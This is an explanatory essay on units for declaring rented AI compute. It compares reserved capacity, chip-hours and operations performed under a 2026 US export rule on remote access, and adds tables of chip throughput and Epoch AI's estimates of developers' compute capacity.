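# Units for declaring rented AI compute: reserved capacity, chip-hours or operations performed

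## What a declaration of rented compute has to measure

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100. The most advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of these chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent compute because such data centres cost so much to build. A compute provider is a company that rents out computing hardware, whether or not it owns the chips, and a tenant is a customer who rents from it.

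Governments have mostly tracked AI chips as goods that cross borders. This misses rentals, because the tenant uses the chips remotely and the chips stay where they are. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule on remote access, which is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A rule like this, or an international agreement that caps AI compute, works only if somebody can state how much compute a tenant received. The three serious candidates for the unit are reserved capacity, chip-hours and operations performed.

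### Why a chip count fits a sale but not a rental

Counting chips works well for a sale, because the buyer holds the hardware and the count stays accurate until someone moves a chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes one way to check the count, in which an inspector visits with a list of serial numbers and checks a random sample of chips against it.

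Suppose a provider rents out its 1,000 chips, either to one tenant for a whole year or to a hundred tenants in turn for about three and a half days each. If the provider declares a chip count for every tenant, the total is 1,000 chips in the first case and 100,000 in the second, although the hardware is the same. The declaration would also list 1,000 chips for every tenant, even though the year-long tenant received a hundred times as much computing as any of the others.

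A tenant may also rent only part of a chip. A provider can divide one H100 into as many as seven instances and give each to a different user (NVIDIA, 2022). If declarations counted only whole chips, seven tenants sharing an H100 would either be counted as having one chip each or be left out entirely.

Rental contracts also differ. In a reserved rental, the tenant commits to a number of chips for months or years and pays whether or not it uses them. In an on-demand rental, the tenant starts and stops when it likes and pays for the time it holds the chips. An interruptible rental (often sold as "spot" capacity) costs less because the provider can take the chips back at short notice.

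### The three units and the formula that links them

Reserved capacity is the hardware that a provider holds for a tenant at a given moment, including under on-demand and interruptible contracts. A provider can state it as the number of chips, their combined peak speed or the electrical power they draw. It does not include how long the tenant holds the hardware. The American remote-access rule depends on how much compute a data centre provides. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

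A chip-hour is one AI chip assigned to one tenant for one hour, whether the chip is busy or idle. Cloud companies and engineers usually call this a GPU-hour, because most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs). Half a chip assigned to a tenant for two hours also counts as one chip-hour.

Operations performed are the total additions and multiplications that the chips carried out over the whole period. The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operations. It is easy to confuse in print with FLOP/s, which means operations per second and measures speed.

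One formula connects all three:

operations performed = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations per second that one chip could theoretically perform. Utilisation is the average share of that peak that the chips reached. Declaring reserved capacity requires only the number of chips and their peak speed. Declaring chip-hours requires the number of chips and the time, but not their speed. Declaring operations performed requires all four factors, including utilisation, which no contract or hardware list contains.

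Take a tenant who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

- Reserved capacity is 1,000 chips, or just under 10¹⁸ operations per second. In the unit that US export controls use, total processing performance (TPP), it comes to about 15.8 million.
- Chip-hours are 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000.
- Operations performed, at 40% utilisation, are 1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds, or about 1.0 × 10²⁴.

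Rentals that use the same number of chip-hours can reserve very different amounts of capacity. A tenant with 100 H100s for 300 days also uses 720,000 chip-hours and, at the same utilisation, performs the same 10²⁴ operations, but never holds more than a tenth of the capacity. Another tenant with 24,000 chips could use the same chip-hours in 30 hours. These differences matter to a regulator who worries about how fast somebody could train a large model, but not to one who worries only about total compute.

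Writers on AI agreements have not settled on one of these units. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that a compute threshold can be set in total operations or processing speed, and mention TPP as another option. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal uses two units. Auditors would add up each customer's compute in FLOP, and a threshold in GPU-hours per quarter could be used to select which customers to audit.

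### Peak speed depends on the number format

The figure of 989 trillion is the H100's peak speed for ordinary "dense" 16-bit arithmetic, in operations per second. NVIDIA's specification page lists twice that, 1,979 trillion, for the SXM version, which goes into large servers. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip part of the work when a model's numbers contain zeros in a regular pattern. When NVIDIA introduced the chip in 2022, it printed the two speeds side by side, as preliminary and rounded values of 1,000 and 2,000 trillion. Anyone who puts the sparse figure into the formula and keeps utilisation at 40% doubles the tenant's total.

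A declaration of "1,000 H100s" is imprecise unless it includes the version. The H100 NVL, a version on a plug-in card, reaches 1,671 trillion operations per second with sparsity, about 16% less than the SXM.

The length of the numbers is a larger complication. A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits, and AI developers have been moving from 16 bits to 8 and now to 4, giving up precision for speed. Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so a chip can process more of them at once. On the H100, going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the dense peak to about 1,979 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that peak, our tenant would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations in the same 30 days on the same chips.

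TPP corrects for this by multiplying speed by bit length. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Data sheets already include that doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 whether calculated from its 16-bit speed (989 × 16) or its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8). The rule gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

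TPP counts only dense speeds, which removes the sparsity problem. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value applies. A licence applicant adds up the TPP of every chip in a consignment, according to the regulation text carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations. The same addition gives the aggregate TPP of a rented cluster.

The correction works as long as halving the number of bits exactly doubles the speed, which is true of the H100 and its successor, the B200, but not of newer chips. Based on the figures NVIDIA publishes for its HGX server boards, a B300 has a TPP of 36,000 in 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and 54,000 in 4-bit. For the Rubin generation, whose specifications are still preliminary, the result is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4. NVIDIA has added circuitry for the shorter formats because it expects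 the demand to be there. A Rubin chip's TPP of 140,000 is therefore more than twice what a tenant doing 16-bit work can get from it.

Many researchers prefer a unit that is easier to picture, the H100-equivalent, which expresses an amount of hardware as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, equate a 10-megawatt data centre with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion also depends on the number format. One Rubin chip equals about four H100s at 16 bits and nearly nine at 8 bits, so a figure in H100-equivalents means little without the format.

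The table shows the same 30-day rental with 1,000 chips from each of four Nvidia generations. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a dense 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

| 1,000 chips for 30 days | Chip-hours | Capacity (million TPP) | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | Operations at 40% utilisation, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 720,000 | 5.0 | 315 | 0.3 × 10²⁴ |
| H100 | 720,000 | 15.8 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
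| B200 | 720,000 | 36 | 2,270 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 720,000 | 140 | 4,040 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |

### Utilisation

No chip runs at its theoretical peak for long, because it has to wait for data from memory or for other chips in the cluster to finish their share of the work. How long it waits depends heavily on the software and the network. Well-tuned AI workloads typically reach 35–50% of peak, and poorly tuned ones can fall to 10–20%. Meta reported 38–43% for training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model. CoreWeave, a compute provider, reports more than 50% on H100-generation chips.

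The tenant with 1,000 H100s performs about 0.26 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at 10% utilisation and about 1.3 × 10²⁴ at 50%, a fivefold difference with the same hardware, the same contract and probably the same bill.

Published utilisation percentages also need adjusting before anyone applies them to a rental, because they usually describe a job while it is running, and a tenant's chips may sit idle between jobs. If the chips in the example are idle for ten of the 30 days and run at 40% for the rest, utilisation over the rental is about 27% and the total drops to 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The percentage also depends on which peak is used, since 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak is the same number of operations per second as 20% of its 8-bit peak. Anyone declaring a utilisation rate therefore has to say which peak it refers to.

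### Three tests for a unit

A well-defined unit can still be useless to a verifier, meaning a regulator, an inspector or another government that has to decide whether to believe a declaration. Three tests of a unit's usefulness matter most.

An outsider needs to be able to audit the declared figure, because the provider and the tenant may both gain from understating it. Even physical hardware can mislead an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already left. A rental leaves even less to inspect once it is over. The remaining evidence is mostly records, such as the billing information and basic data on hardware use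 that, as Heim and colleagues point out, every provider has. A unit is auditable only as far as such evidence supports it.

The declared figure should remain comparable when a provider mixes chips of different generations. Otherwise, a tenant could gain computing power by moving to newer chips without the verifier seeing any change in the declared number. In the table, 16-bit speed per chip rises almost thirteenfold from the A100 to Rubin. Mixed fleets are normal because large providers run several generations side by side, and some run chips from several designers.

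A verifier needs to check whether the totals in a declaration match a hardware inventory, which is a declared list of chips by type, number and location. A mismatch can expose undeclared chips or tenants. Rentals, the provider's own use and idle hardware should together account for every chip on the list. If a provider has declared 1,000 chips, and on a given day rents out 900 and uses 300 for its own models, then either its records are wrong or at least 200 chips are missing from the inventory. The total has to include own use because several of the largest providers also develop AI, and Heim and colleagues warn that a company should not be able to escape oversight by labelling its computing as internal. The account has to be complete because, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, undetected chips can by themselves break an agreement with a compute threshold if their combined compute exceeds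 it.

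## The 2026 US remote-access rule: a limit on capacity

For most of the history of cloud computing, renting out a chip did not count as exporting it under US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, took the position in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agency reaffirmed this in 2014. A company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in another country, and export law gave nobody a reason to measure how much compute the company received.

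The rule that changed this, 15 CFR 744.24 of the export regulations, took effect on November 19, 2026, and limits capacity. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is peak speed times bit length, summed over the chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to several "linked data centers" taken together.

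A rental that crosses the limit is still legal with a licence. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, according to the preamble of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). If a data centre starts providing that much compute to covered companies after its chips have arrived, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get one.

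Capacity suits this kind of rule because the exporter must decide before the chips leave. It can ask a data centre how many chips it plans to reserve for which customers, but it can't find out how busy those customers will keep them. If the limit were set in operations performed, the exporter would have to guess.

### The limit in chips

An H100's highest TPP is 15,832, at 8 bits. To stay under 12,000,000, a data centre can provide at most 757 H100s, or 333 B200s at 36,000 each. The table gives the same calculation for other generations, and its last column shows how much 16-bit computing the permitted chips offer.

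| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Their 16-bit peak in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 758 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 758 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 505 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 140,000 | 85 | 344 |

Aggregate TPP works well as a unit for mixed fleets when comparing the A100 with the B200. The limit allows one-seventh as many B200s as A100s, so the permitted computing power stays the same. A chip-hour limit would have let a tenant get seven times the computing power by upgrading.

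The B300 and Rubin are exceptions, because their TPP reflects formats shorter than 16 bits. A tenant doing 16-bit work on them reaches the limit with less computing power than a tenant on H100s. A Rubin tenant doing 8-bit work would have almost no such disadvantage. This error is the safer kind for a regulator, since the declared figure overstates what the tenant can do. But two tenants with the same declared capacity may have very different amounts of usable compute.

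The limit is low in absolute terms. NVIDIA sells its latest chips in racks of 72, so one rack of Rubins would use 84% of the limit and a second would exceed it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to about 16,000 H100s, more than twenty times the permitted number.

### Whose capacity counts, and at what moment

The limit could apply to each covered tenant's capacity separately or to the combined capacity of all covered tenants in the data centre. The preamble's wording fits either reading. In one place the Bureau describes compute provided to "an entity" headquartered in a covered country, and in others to "companies". The law firms' summaries differ in the same way, with Wiley writing "an entity" and Morrison Foerster writing "companies".

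Whether a data centre needs a licence can depend on whether capacity is summed per tenant or across all covered tenants. Suppose a data centre rents 200 H100s to each of ten covered companies. Each tenant has about 3.2 million TPP, roughly a quarter of the limit, but together they have 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the limit. If capacity is summed per tenant, the data centre needs no licence and could take on a hundred more such customers. A large customer could also divide its rental among several subsidiaries, and the operator would have to work out which accounts belong together. Summing across all covered tenants removes that problem, although ten unrelated small companies would then trigger a rule about large-scale computing.

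Morrison Foerster apply the threshold to the site, so an operator would compare the limit with the total for one data centre or a linked group. They also suggest that operators consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the compute that serves everyone else. That advice makes most sense if the total combines all covered customers at a site. An operator that wants to be sure of staying under the limit should calculate it that way.

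A similar difficulty arises because the number of chips a tenant uses can change from hour to hour. TPP is a peak figure, so it doesn't depend on how heavily the tenant uses each chip, but it does depend on how many chips are counted. An on-demand customer who runs 3,000 H100s for six hours every night and none for the rest of the day has a highest capacity of 47.5 million TPP, about four times the limit, but an average of 750 chips, which is just under it. The contract may include neither number, because cloud companies usually give on-demand customers a quota, which is the maximum number of chips they may start at once. If the quota is 5,000, contracted capacity is 79 million TPP whether or not the customer starts any chips.

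The Bureau describes the control as concerning "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". "Access" seems closer to what a tenant can use than to its average use, which would favour declaring either the quota or the highest number of chips. A declaration form would need to specify which. The highest number is the easiest of the three measures to defend, because a provider's own records show when it assigned each chip and to whom. A quota is often little more than an account setting, and a provider can set it far above what it has in stock.

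Indirect access is harder to express as capacity. A company may rent no chips and instead send questions to a language model that a provider runs on 5,000 H100s for thousands of customers. No particular chip is reserved for that company. The provider could assign it a share of the 5,000 in proportion to its traffic, but this would be an estimate of use, and the main advantage of reserved capacity is that it can be read directly from a contract or an assignment record. Resale is simpler because the chips are the same at every step. If one provider leases chips to another, which rents them to a covered company, those chips are counted toward the covered company's total.

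One exemption from the licence requirement covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. These systems run on the same chips as language models. If a covered company rents 1,000 H100s and uses 300 of them for recommendations, the remaining 700 are under the limit, but an inspector can't see this from a hardware list or a rental contract. The company could also move chips from one job to the other overnight. Capacity is normally the only unit that requires no knowledge of the tenant's work, but the exemption removes part of that advantage because it depends on what the chips are doing.

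### What a limit without duration permits

The number of hours does not appear anywhere in aggregate TPP. The table compares two rentals at 40% utilisation and 16 bits.

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Over the limit? | Chip-hours | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s for a year | 12.0 million (just under) | No | 6.6 million | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 50,000 H100s for an hour | 792 million | Yes | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² |

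The tenant under the limit performs about 130 times as many operations as the tenant at 66 times the limit. The 50,000 chips would have to run for five and a half days to match that total. The smaller tenant can also renew, and after two years it would have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. It could reach that figure in one year by switching to 8-bit numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

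The rule limits the rate of computing but not the total, and how serious a defect this is depends on what the regulator fears. The limit does prevent a company from training a competitive model, which requires a lot of compute in a few months. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to keep 757 H100s busy for four years. A company that started such a project under the limit today would finish in late 2030, with a model that was already out of date when training began.

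The Bureau also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and for this a rate is arguably the natural measure, because the number of requests a model can answer per second depends on the capacity available to it at that moment. A company whose service needs 5,000 H100s at busy times gets little help from being allowed 757 indefinitely.

A capacity limit implies a loose ceiling on operations. If 757 H100s ran at their full theoretical speed for a whole year, they would perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations. No tenant comes close to full speed, so the true figure will always be lower. A verifier can therefore calculate the maximum a tenant could have performed from capacity and elapsed time, without utilisation data. The ceiling on total operations rises by the same amount each year, indefinitely.

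The hour-long burst shows the opposite problem. It far exceeds the limit but performs only 7 × 10²² operations, less than a five-hundredth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed. The rule therefore requires a licence for a rental that the Bureau has little reason to care about. A regulator could avoid this by averaging capacity over a period such as 30 days, so that the tenant with 50,000 chips for an hour would count as having 69. But a limit on average capacity over a fixed period is equivalent to a limit on chip-hours. A 30-day average of 757 H100s equals 545,000 H100-hours a month, and a tenant could use all of them by renting 50,000 chips for about eleven hours.

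Short rentals also make the limit harder to audit. An inspector can count the chips assigned to covered tenants on the day of a visit, but that count does not cover other days. To show that a data centre never exceeded 12,000,000 TPP, the operator has to record the start and end times of every chip's assignments. Adding up the durations of those assignments gives the chip-hours. Declaring capacity under a limit that applies at all times therefore requires almost the same paperwork as declaring chip-hours, but omits the chip-hours figure, which is more informative.

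### Splitting a rental across sites

If the limit applied to each data centre separately, a provider could get round it by offering a covered customer 750 H100s in each of ten data centres. Each data centre would provide 11.9 million TPP, but the customer would have 7,500 H100s with a total of nearly 119 million TPP.

The linking rule addresses this. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as linked if a network lets them pool their resources, share work and copy data to one another, so that they operate as one. If the ten buildings meet that description, the provider adds up their capacity, which comes to ten times the limit. The firm advises operators with several sites to work out whether the rule might treat those sites as one. Large cloud companies have the most to assess, because much of the service they sell involves moving workloads and copying data between buildings.

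If the buildings are not linked, the customer keeps its 7,500 chips, but their usefulness depends on the job. Chips training a large model exchange results after every step, often every few seconds, and any group without fast connections to the others sits idle most of the time. Ten separate clusters of 750 chips can train ten modest models far more easily than one large model. The linking rule is therefore about right for conventional training, because sites that can't work together don't add up to a large cluster.

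Running a model is different because users' requests are independent of each other. A company can put a copy of its model in each of the ten buildings and send every user to the nearest one. The buildings don't need to be connected, and the service is as large as it would have been in a single building. The definition therefore works much less well for the Bureau's second concern.

Even training no longer always needs a fast link between clusters. In methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each cluster works on its own for hundreds of steps before it exchanges results with the others, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. A tenant could rent from two providers that have no dealings with each other and join the clusters with its own software. Each provider would correctly report that it had not linked its data centre to any other. Only the tenant would be certain to know about the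 link, though a network engineer might suspect it from the traffic.

An auditor can calculate aggregate TPP from a hardware list and assignment records. To assess linking, the auditor also needs evidence of whether two sites operate as a unified whole, which depends on the network design and on how the provider's scheduling software treats them. A configuration update can change the answer, and with it the declared figure, by a factor of ten in the example, without any change to the contracts or the location of the chips.

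### The same measure for shipped chips

The best argument for aggregate TPP is that the United States was already using it for hardware. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have given most countries a standard allocation of 790 million TPP in advanced chips. That is roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could double its allocation through government-to-government commitments. Under an exception for smaller orders, a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on its country's allocation. The Bureau never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that introduced the limit on rentals.

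The calculation remained in use after the policy ended. In August 2026, licence applicants still had to state aggregate TPP, and the text on CustomsMobile required a separate application and total for each country with an allocation. The Bureau therefore already has a routine for collecting the figure, and exporters know how to produce it.

A shared unit makes some comparisons easy, because nobody has to convert chip types or estimate utilisation. For example, licence files might show that a data centre received chips with a combined 100 million TPP, while its operator declares that it provides 10 million to covered tenants. That declaration accounts for a tenth of the capacity, and the operator should be able to say how the rest is used. However, licence files cover only shipments that needed a licence, and chips may have moved or broken since they arrived.

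TPP totals work differently for shipments and rentals, however. Shipped TPP can be added up over time because the chips stay in the country for years, so each shipment under the Diffusion Rule would have permanently used up part of the country's allocation. A rental occupies capacity only until the tenant leaves. If 757 H100s go to a different company every week, the year's rentals add up to 623 million TPP, although the data centre never provides more than 12 million at once. A total of rented TPP therefore measures capacity only if it covers rentals running at the same time.

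The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, also uses this measure. It allowed licensed exports to China of chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200, with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads from its memory) under 6,500 gigabytes per second. To get a licence, an exporter has to show that the aggregate TPP it sends will not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP it ships to US customers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

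A passage in the Federal Register words that ratio differently, setting the cap at half of the US shipments "of that product" without mentioning TPP. The two versions give the same limit for a single product, because every H200 has the same TPP, but they give different limits if an exporter may pool its products. If a company sells 100,000 H200s and 200,000 B200s in the United States, half of its H200 sales is 50,000 chips. Half of its total TPP is 4.4 billion, which would allow it to export about 277,000 H200s. With pooling, a performance-weighted unit lets a company use US sales of fast chips to justify exporting a much larger number of slow chips, so the rules on pooling are as important as the unit.

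The same January rule covered remote access without using a unit of compute. ArentFox Schiff reports that exporters must give the Bureau a list of the remote cloud users they expect in China, Belarus, Cuba and several other countries, and must describe how the recipient will check its customers. A list of names does not distinguish a student with one chip from a company with ten thousand, but the November threshold adds a measure of quantity.

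Measuring both rules in aggregate TPP also shows how much they differ. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimates that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, nearly all of them H200s. A million H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 billion, some 1,300 times the amount that a data centre abroad may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Those exports need licences too, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but a regulator using chips for one rule and chip-hours for the other would have had trouble comparing them.

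### How chip designers changed the measure

TPP exists in its present form because an earlier measure failed. The October 2022 controls applied to a chip only if its speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both thresholds, with 4,992 and exactly 600. NVIDIA then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. They kept the AI processing speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so the controls did not apply to them.

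A year later the Bureau revised the limits in a package that it described as closing loopholes, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported at the time. The Bureau dropped the data-exchange condition and made a TPP of 4,800 sufficient by itself, which brought in the A800 and H800. It also anticipated the next move. A designer might make chips just below 4,800 and sell customers twice as many, so the Bureau added a measure called performance density:

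performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area, counting only silicon made with modern manufacturing processes. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now fell into the strictest category if its performance density reached 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 would need an area of more than 810 square millimetres to stay out of that category. That is about the size of the H100 and close to the largest chip that factories can print. Designers could still make a slower chip, but they would have to use as much silicon as for a fast one.

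NVIDIA did so anyway with the H20. The chip had a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, so the 2023 limits did not cover it. It made up for slow arithmetic with fast memory, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with the H100's 3,350. Fast memory is especially useful for running language models because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, because of its memory bandwidth and its connections to other chips. The bandwidth condition in the January 2026 rule followed the same reasoning.

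The rental limit relies on a measure that chip designers have already learned to work around. Aggregate TPP leaves out memory, so a tenant can replace 757 H100s with 757 H200s, gain over 40% more memory bandwidth, and report the same capacity. An H20 has eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of TPP as an H100. Aggregate TPP also leaves out the speed of communication between chips, so a cluster of H800s counts the same as an equally large cluster of H100s, even though the H100s are better at training together. The linking rule accounts for connections between buildings, but how the operator wires the chips within a building doesn't change the total.

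The chip-level limits also determine which hardware the rental rule covers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies to chips in export-control category 3A090, except separately sold memory, and to related categories for computers and other equipment. Chips outside those categories do not trigger the requirement, however many a data centre installs. Designers therefore still have a reason to make chips that fall just below the limits, and providers that serve covered customers have a new reason to buy them.

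### The open comment period

The Bureau issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it is in force while the public can still comment on it, through January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for industry to consider commenting on.

An operator with many small tenants has the strongest interest in having capacity summed per tenant, because it could then accept customers without keeping a running total. A regulator has the opposite interest. Both would benefit from a definition of when capacity counts, since an operator that can't tell whether a six-hour peak counts must assume it does.

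The threshold will need review even if nobody objects to it now. As chips get faster, it takes fewer of them to reach 12,000,000 TPP, from 2,403 in the A100 generation to about 85 in the Rubin generation. A limit meant to define "significant" compute could end up covering a single rack. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so the same 12,000,000 TPP will produce more capable models every year. A fixed TPP figure adjusts for neither trend, though the first is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it.

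## Epoch AI's estimates: rented capacity stated in electrical power

Companies often announce their largest rentals in megawatts or gigawatts rather than chips or TPP. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). In November, the provider TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X chips over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

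Both figures state reserved capacity as electrical power. The TensorWave announcement also names the chip. When the chip isn't named, a reader has to work out what hardware the power would run.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates rented capacity for the largest developers. It maintains one dataset of who owns the world's AI chips and another of who uses them. Both measure capacity in H100-equivalents at 8 bits.

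### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In January 2026 its chief financial officer disclosed that its data-centre capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into numbers of chips.

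Converting OpenAI's gigawatts into H100-equivalents requires knowing whether they measure IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak draw of the servers and other computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply, and is typically 20–50% higher. OpenAI doesn't specify which one its figures measure. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% probability, partly because facility power would imply that OpenAI had only a little over a million H100-equivalents, which seems too low. After allowing for rounding and errors in OpenAI's number, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1,950 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

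OpenAI has not published a list of its chips either. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps rented chips for several years, and that the capacity it adds each year has the same mix of chips, by share of power, as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier. The delay allows for installation. If Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that need 1,000, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. A tenant that added 100 megawatts would then get 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s, or 40,000 chips of each type.

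Epoch AI estimates that each H100 requires 1,453 watts. The chip draws up to 700 watts, but a server needs 1,275 watts per chip once its other processors, memory and networking are included. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.14 to cover the remaining IT equipment. The total excludes cooling, which matters only if the starting figure was facility power.

CoreWeave's disclosures support this number. In 2024 the company added 290 megawatts and 197,000 chips, almost all of them H100s or the similar H200, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owner dataset. That is 1,472 watts per chip, about 1% above the figure Epoch AI derived from server specifications.

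The last step is to convert megawatts into H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's estimated mix was about 1.48 H100-generation chips for every B200-generation chip. A B200 in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. The mix therefore provides about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and 1,950 megawatts would provide 1.84 million. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes some older A100s, gives a median of 1.74 million and a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

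Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's spending on cloud compute, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of the year by the going price of a chip-hour and by the hours in a year gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000. Given a gap that large, the close match for 2025 is probably partly luck.

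These are the current estimates for all five developers in the user dataset.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

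The estimate for Anthropic also starts from power, but the figure comes from a rival, and a regulator would want a better source. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo telling investors that OpenAI had the advantage in computing. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's own figure, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the gap.

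All the figures in the table are also a year old. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to have more than tripled as a result.

### The same 100 megawatts with different chips

The next table uses Epoch AI's figures to show what 100 megawatts of IT power can support if all the chips are of one type. Trainium2 is Amazon's own AI chip, which Anthropic rents in large numbers. The B200 and B300 entries refer to the versions of those chips used in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks.

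| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 68,800 | 1.00 | 68,800 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 114,800 | 0.66 | 75,400 |
| B200 | 2,090 W | 47,800 | 2.53 | 121,000 |
| B300 | 2,216 W | 45,100 | 2.53 | 114,000 |

For the same electricity, B200s give the tenant 76% more computing power than H100s, with 30% fewer chips. The newer B300 does slightly worse than the B200 because Nvidia improved its 4-bit speed and the comparison uses 8-bit speed.

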